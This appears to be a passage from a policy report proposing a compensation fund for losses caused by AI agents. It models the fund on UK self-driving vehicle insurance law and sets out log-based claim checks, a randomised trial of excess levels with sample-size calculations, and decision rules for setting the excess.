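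### A worked model: the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018

Britain already has rules like these for self-driving vehicles. Under the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, the insurer must compensate anyone injured in an accident that an insured vehicle causes while driving itself, including the person in the driving seat. Claimants do not have to prove that the vehicle was defective.

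Suppose a car driving itself hits a pedestrian. The pedestrian suffers £60,000 of harm, and the owner, who is in the car, suffers £40,000. The owner had ignored a safety-critical software update, and this directly caused the crash.

1. The insurer owes the pedestrian £60,000. It can't subtract an excess, because the Act bars insurers from limiting this liability except over software.
2. The policy may exclude the owner's own £40,000, because the owner knew or should have known that the update was safety-critical. The same applies if the owner altered the software in a way that the policy prohibits.
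3. The insurer may recover the £60,000 from the owner, as far as the policy provides.
4. If somebody else is also liable to the pedestrian, such as the manufacturer, the insurer can claim from them once it has settled the pedestrian's claim. Should it recover more than it paid, the surplus goes to the pedestrian.

The owner therefore pays for their own carelessness without reducing the pedestrian's compensation, which is the main feature an AI fund should copy. The Act also protects insured people other than the policyholder by applying an exclusion for altered software to them only if they knew that the policy prohibited the change.

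The insurer also pays less if the injured person, whether a pedestrian or the car's owner, helped to cause the accident. It pays the person in charge of the car nothing if the accident was wholly due to their negligence in letting the car start driving itself when it wasn't appropriate. That is similar to a user giving an AI agent a task that its maker has told people not to give it.

The model would need some changes to suit AI agents. The Act covers death, injury and damage to property, but not damage to the vehicle itself or purely financial loss, so a similar scheme would not refund the duplicate invoice. The duty to update software also depends on knowing which updates matter. The Act calls an update "safety-critical" if using the vehicle without it would be unsafe. The law firm Mills & Reeve criticised this definition as circular when the Act was still a bill, but Parliament kept it.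 An AI fund could require developers to label such updates and, when deciding claims, disregard any missed update that had no label. Many agents run on the developer's servers and update automatically, so the rule would matter mainly for firms that run their own copy of a model.

The 2018 Act's liability rules have been in force since April 2021, but they apply only to vehicles on an official list. The government had not published one by February 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Liability to Licensing* (2026). The law firm describes the Act as already governing compensation, but without a list the Act covers no vehicles, so there is no record of how its rules affect owners' care.

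The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* will replace the list with a system of authorisation. It will also change the test for insurance from whether the vehicle has cover to whether the person using it does. The insurer-pays-first rule and the software exclusions remain. These amendments were not in force when the Act passed, and the government's *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme* gives 2027 as the target for starting the new system.

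Some other parts of the 2024 Act already apply. Since 1 January 2026, the criminal offence of tampering with a vehicle has covered its software, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*. Permits for self-driving taxi and bus services became available in May. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reports that from 7 January 2027 companies may not market a vehicle as "self-driving" or "driverless" unless it is on the list or has authorisation. The marketing rule matters for claims too, because a driver who believes an advertisement and stops watching the road may be less careless than the company that wrote it. The same applies to a user who trusts an agent sold as needing no supervision.

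Jess Scaife of the insurer Intact thinks motor insurers are not yet ready for disputes over liability and recovery involving these vehicles (Hughes, 2026, *Intact’s Scaife unpicks software liability in motor claims*). An AI fund would face the same problem with more companies involved in each claim, which is a good reason to keep victims out of these disputes.

### Catching false claims without delaying honest ones

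Anyone who crashes a car with a self-driving mode has a reason to say that the car was driving, because the insurer would then pay for their injuries. If they were driving themselves, they pay an excess, may lose their no-claims discount and usually can't claim for their own injuries, according to the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*. A user who booked the wrong flight has a similar reason to blame their AI agent.

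Logs can settle most of these disputes. Countries are negotiating UN rules under which a vehicle would record when it starts and stops driving itself, when a person overrides it and when it detects a collision. In Britain, the Law Commissions recommended a 39-month retention period for the data insurers need. That covers the three years people have to bring an injury claim, plus three months to retrieve the records. An AI fund should likewise make platforms keep their logs past the deadline for victims' claims.

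Getting access to this data is harder. The UK government accepts that insurers need the data but has not decided how to make companies share it. Hogan Lovells' *Insurance at the front line of automated vehicle regulation* describes an unresolved debate over whether insurers should see only the system's status or much fuller operating records. A compensation fund can avoid some of these problems by making disclosure a condition of membership. The platform would send only the log for the disputed transaction, within a day of the claim.

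The fund could then pay small claims that match the log immediately and audit some of them later. Random audits alone are a weak deterrent. If the fund audits a tenth of claims, a false claim for £300 is worth trying unless the penalty exceeds £2,700 on top of repayment. If comparing claims with logs exposes 60% of false ones, a penalty of just over £200 is enough to deter it. Logs won't expose every false claim. A user could deliberately tell an agent to book the wrong dates and then claim that it misunderstood, so the fund should also look for people who keep making such claims.

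Large claims justify more investigation, and in the UK they took longer to close. Firms closed 78% of claims within five business days, but those claims made up only 60% of the money. An AI fund could pay the undisputed part of a large claim at once and investigate the rest. It should also avoid treating claimants as suspects. One interviewee told Frontier Economics about a victim who felt that her bank had treated her worse than the criminal had.

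Prompt payment should also lead users to report more AI failures, and sooner, because it makes small losses worth the trouble of reporting. Suppose a faulty update costs 1,000 users £31 each every day. Users lose £930,000 if the developer learns of the fault after 30 days, but £93,000 if it learns after three. Users' reports are especially useful because deployers with experience-rated contributions have a reason not to report failures themselves. No study has yet measured how prompt payment affects the reporting of AI failures.

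### How a fund could learn whether care is falling

The UK's mandatory refund rule applied to every firm on the same day, so Frontier Economics had no comparison group when it evaluated the rule. A new fund can avoid this problem by collecting data before it pays any compensation.

For six months before launch, platforms would record how often users open a payment list before approving it, how long they spend on it, how often they correct the agent and how often they lose money. Every platform should count losses the same way, which UK firms did not do. Platforms could also add an obvious error to a few lists, with users' general consent, and block the payment whether or not the user notices. The share of these errors that users catch is a much better measure of care than how often they open the list.

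The fund would then open in stages. A random third of deployers could join at the start, another third six months later and the rest after a year. If care falls among the first group's users but not among users of deployers still waiting to join, the fund is the likely cause. The same comparison would show whether deployers themselves take less care.

Once a deployer has joined, the fund would give its users an excess of £0, £100 or £250 at random. Letting them choose would spoil the test, because people who expect to lose money would pick the lowest. Nobody would be worse off than without a fund. In the late 1970s, researchers at the RAND Corporation ran a similar field experiment, giving American families different levels of health cover at random. It was the first experiment on moral hazard in health insurance, according to Chicago Booth's *Healthcare and the Moral Hazard Problem*.

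The trial has to be large because losses are rare. Suppose that 1.0% of users with a £100 excess lose money in a year, and the fund wants to detect a rise to 1.2% among users with no excess. The usual method is a two-sided test comparing two proportions, with a 5% significance level (the risk of seeing a difference when there is none) and 80% power (the chance of detecting the rise if it is real). Each group then needs

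*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

users, where *p*₁ is 0.010 and *p*₂ is 0.012. That gives

*n* = 7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.0119) / 0.002² ≈ 42,700.

The fund would expect about 427 people in one group and 512 in the other to lose money. A test with three groups would need roughly 128,000 users in total. Raising the statistical power to 90% would take about 57,000 users per group.

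Two mistakes could greatly increase the number of users the test needs. The first is assigning the excess by deployer rather than by user, because users of the same product tend to have similar losses. If each deployer has 500 users, and 0.2% of the variation in losses comes from differences between deployers, the required number doubles to about 85,000 users per group. The second is failing to tell users the terms. If only a quarter of users knew about their excess, a 20% rise in losses among them would look like a 5% rise overall, and each group would need about 637,000 users.

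The fund could detect a change in how often users check for errors within weeks, while measuring loss rates takes a year. About 1,530 users per group are enough to detect a fall from 60% to 55% in the share who catch a planted error.

The trial should count losses using the platforms' logs, supported by a survey of users, rather than claims. Someone with no excess will claim for a £60 mistake that someone with a £100 excess would not report, so claims would differ even if both were equally careful. The trial should also track low-value losses separately, because refunds should affect them most. A rise only in very large losses would point to some other cause.

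Repeat losses are the most direct sign that a refund has made somebody careless, but they will take several years to measure. With about 430 people per group suffering a first loss, the trial would be just large enough to detect a doubling of the share who lose money again, from 5% to 10%, and would probably miss a smaller increase.

### When to raise the excess and when to remove it

A higher excess is justified only if the harm it prevents is worth more than the time users spend on extra checking, so the fund has to measure both. If the average loss is £400, a rise in the annual loss rate from 1.0% to 1.2% costs 80p per user per year, which is three minutes of a user's time at £16 an hour. If an excess prevents that rise but makes each user spend ten more minutes a year checking, users are better off without it, unless the losses also cause a lot of distress.

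| Result after a year | What the fund should do |
|---|---|
| Users with a £250 excess lose clearly less than those with £100, catch more planted errors, and spend little extra time | Raise the excess to £250 |
| Users with no excess lose clearly more than those with £100, but £250 adds nothing | Keep £100 |
| Users with no excess lose no more than those with £100, and the margin of error rules out a rise of 0.2 percentage points | Remove the excess |
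| The excess saves less than the time users spend on extra checks | Remove the excess |
| Many users with an excess don't report losses well above it | Remove the excess, or pay for prompt reports |

Testing the third row requires a large trial, because a small one would often find no difference even if refunds did make people careless. With 42,700 users in each group and a loss rate of 1.0% in both, the margin of error is about 0.13 percentage points, small enough to rule out a rise of 0.2 points.

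Some results don't justify changing the excess. If claims rise but logged losses don't, more victims are coming forward, which is the fund's purpose. If losses rise equally in all three groups, the most likely cause is a change in the product, such as a model update, and a higher excess would make users pay for that change.
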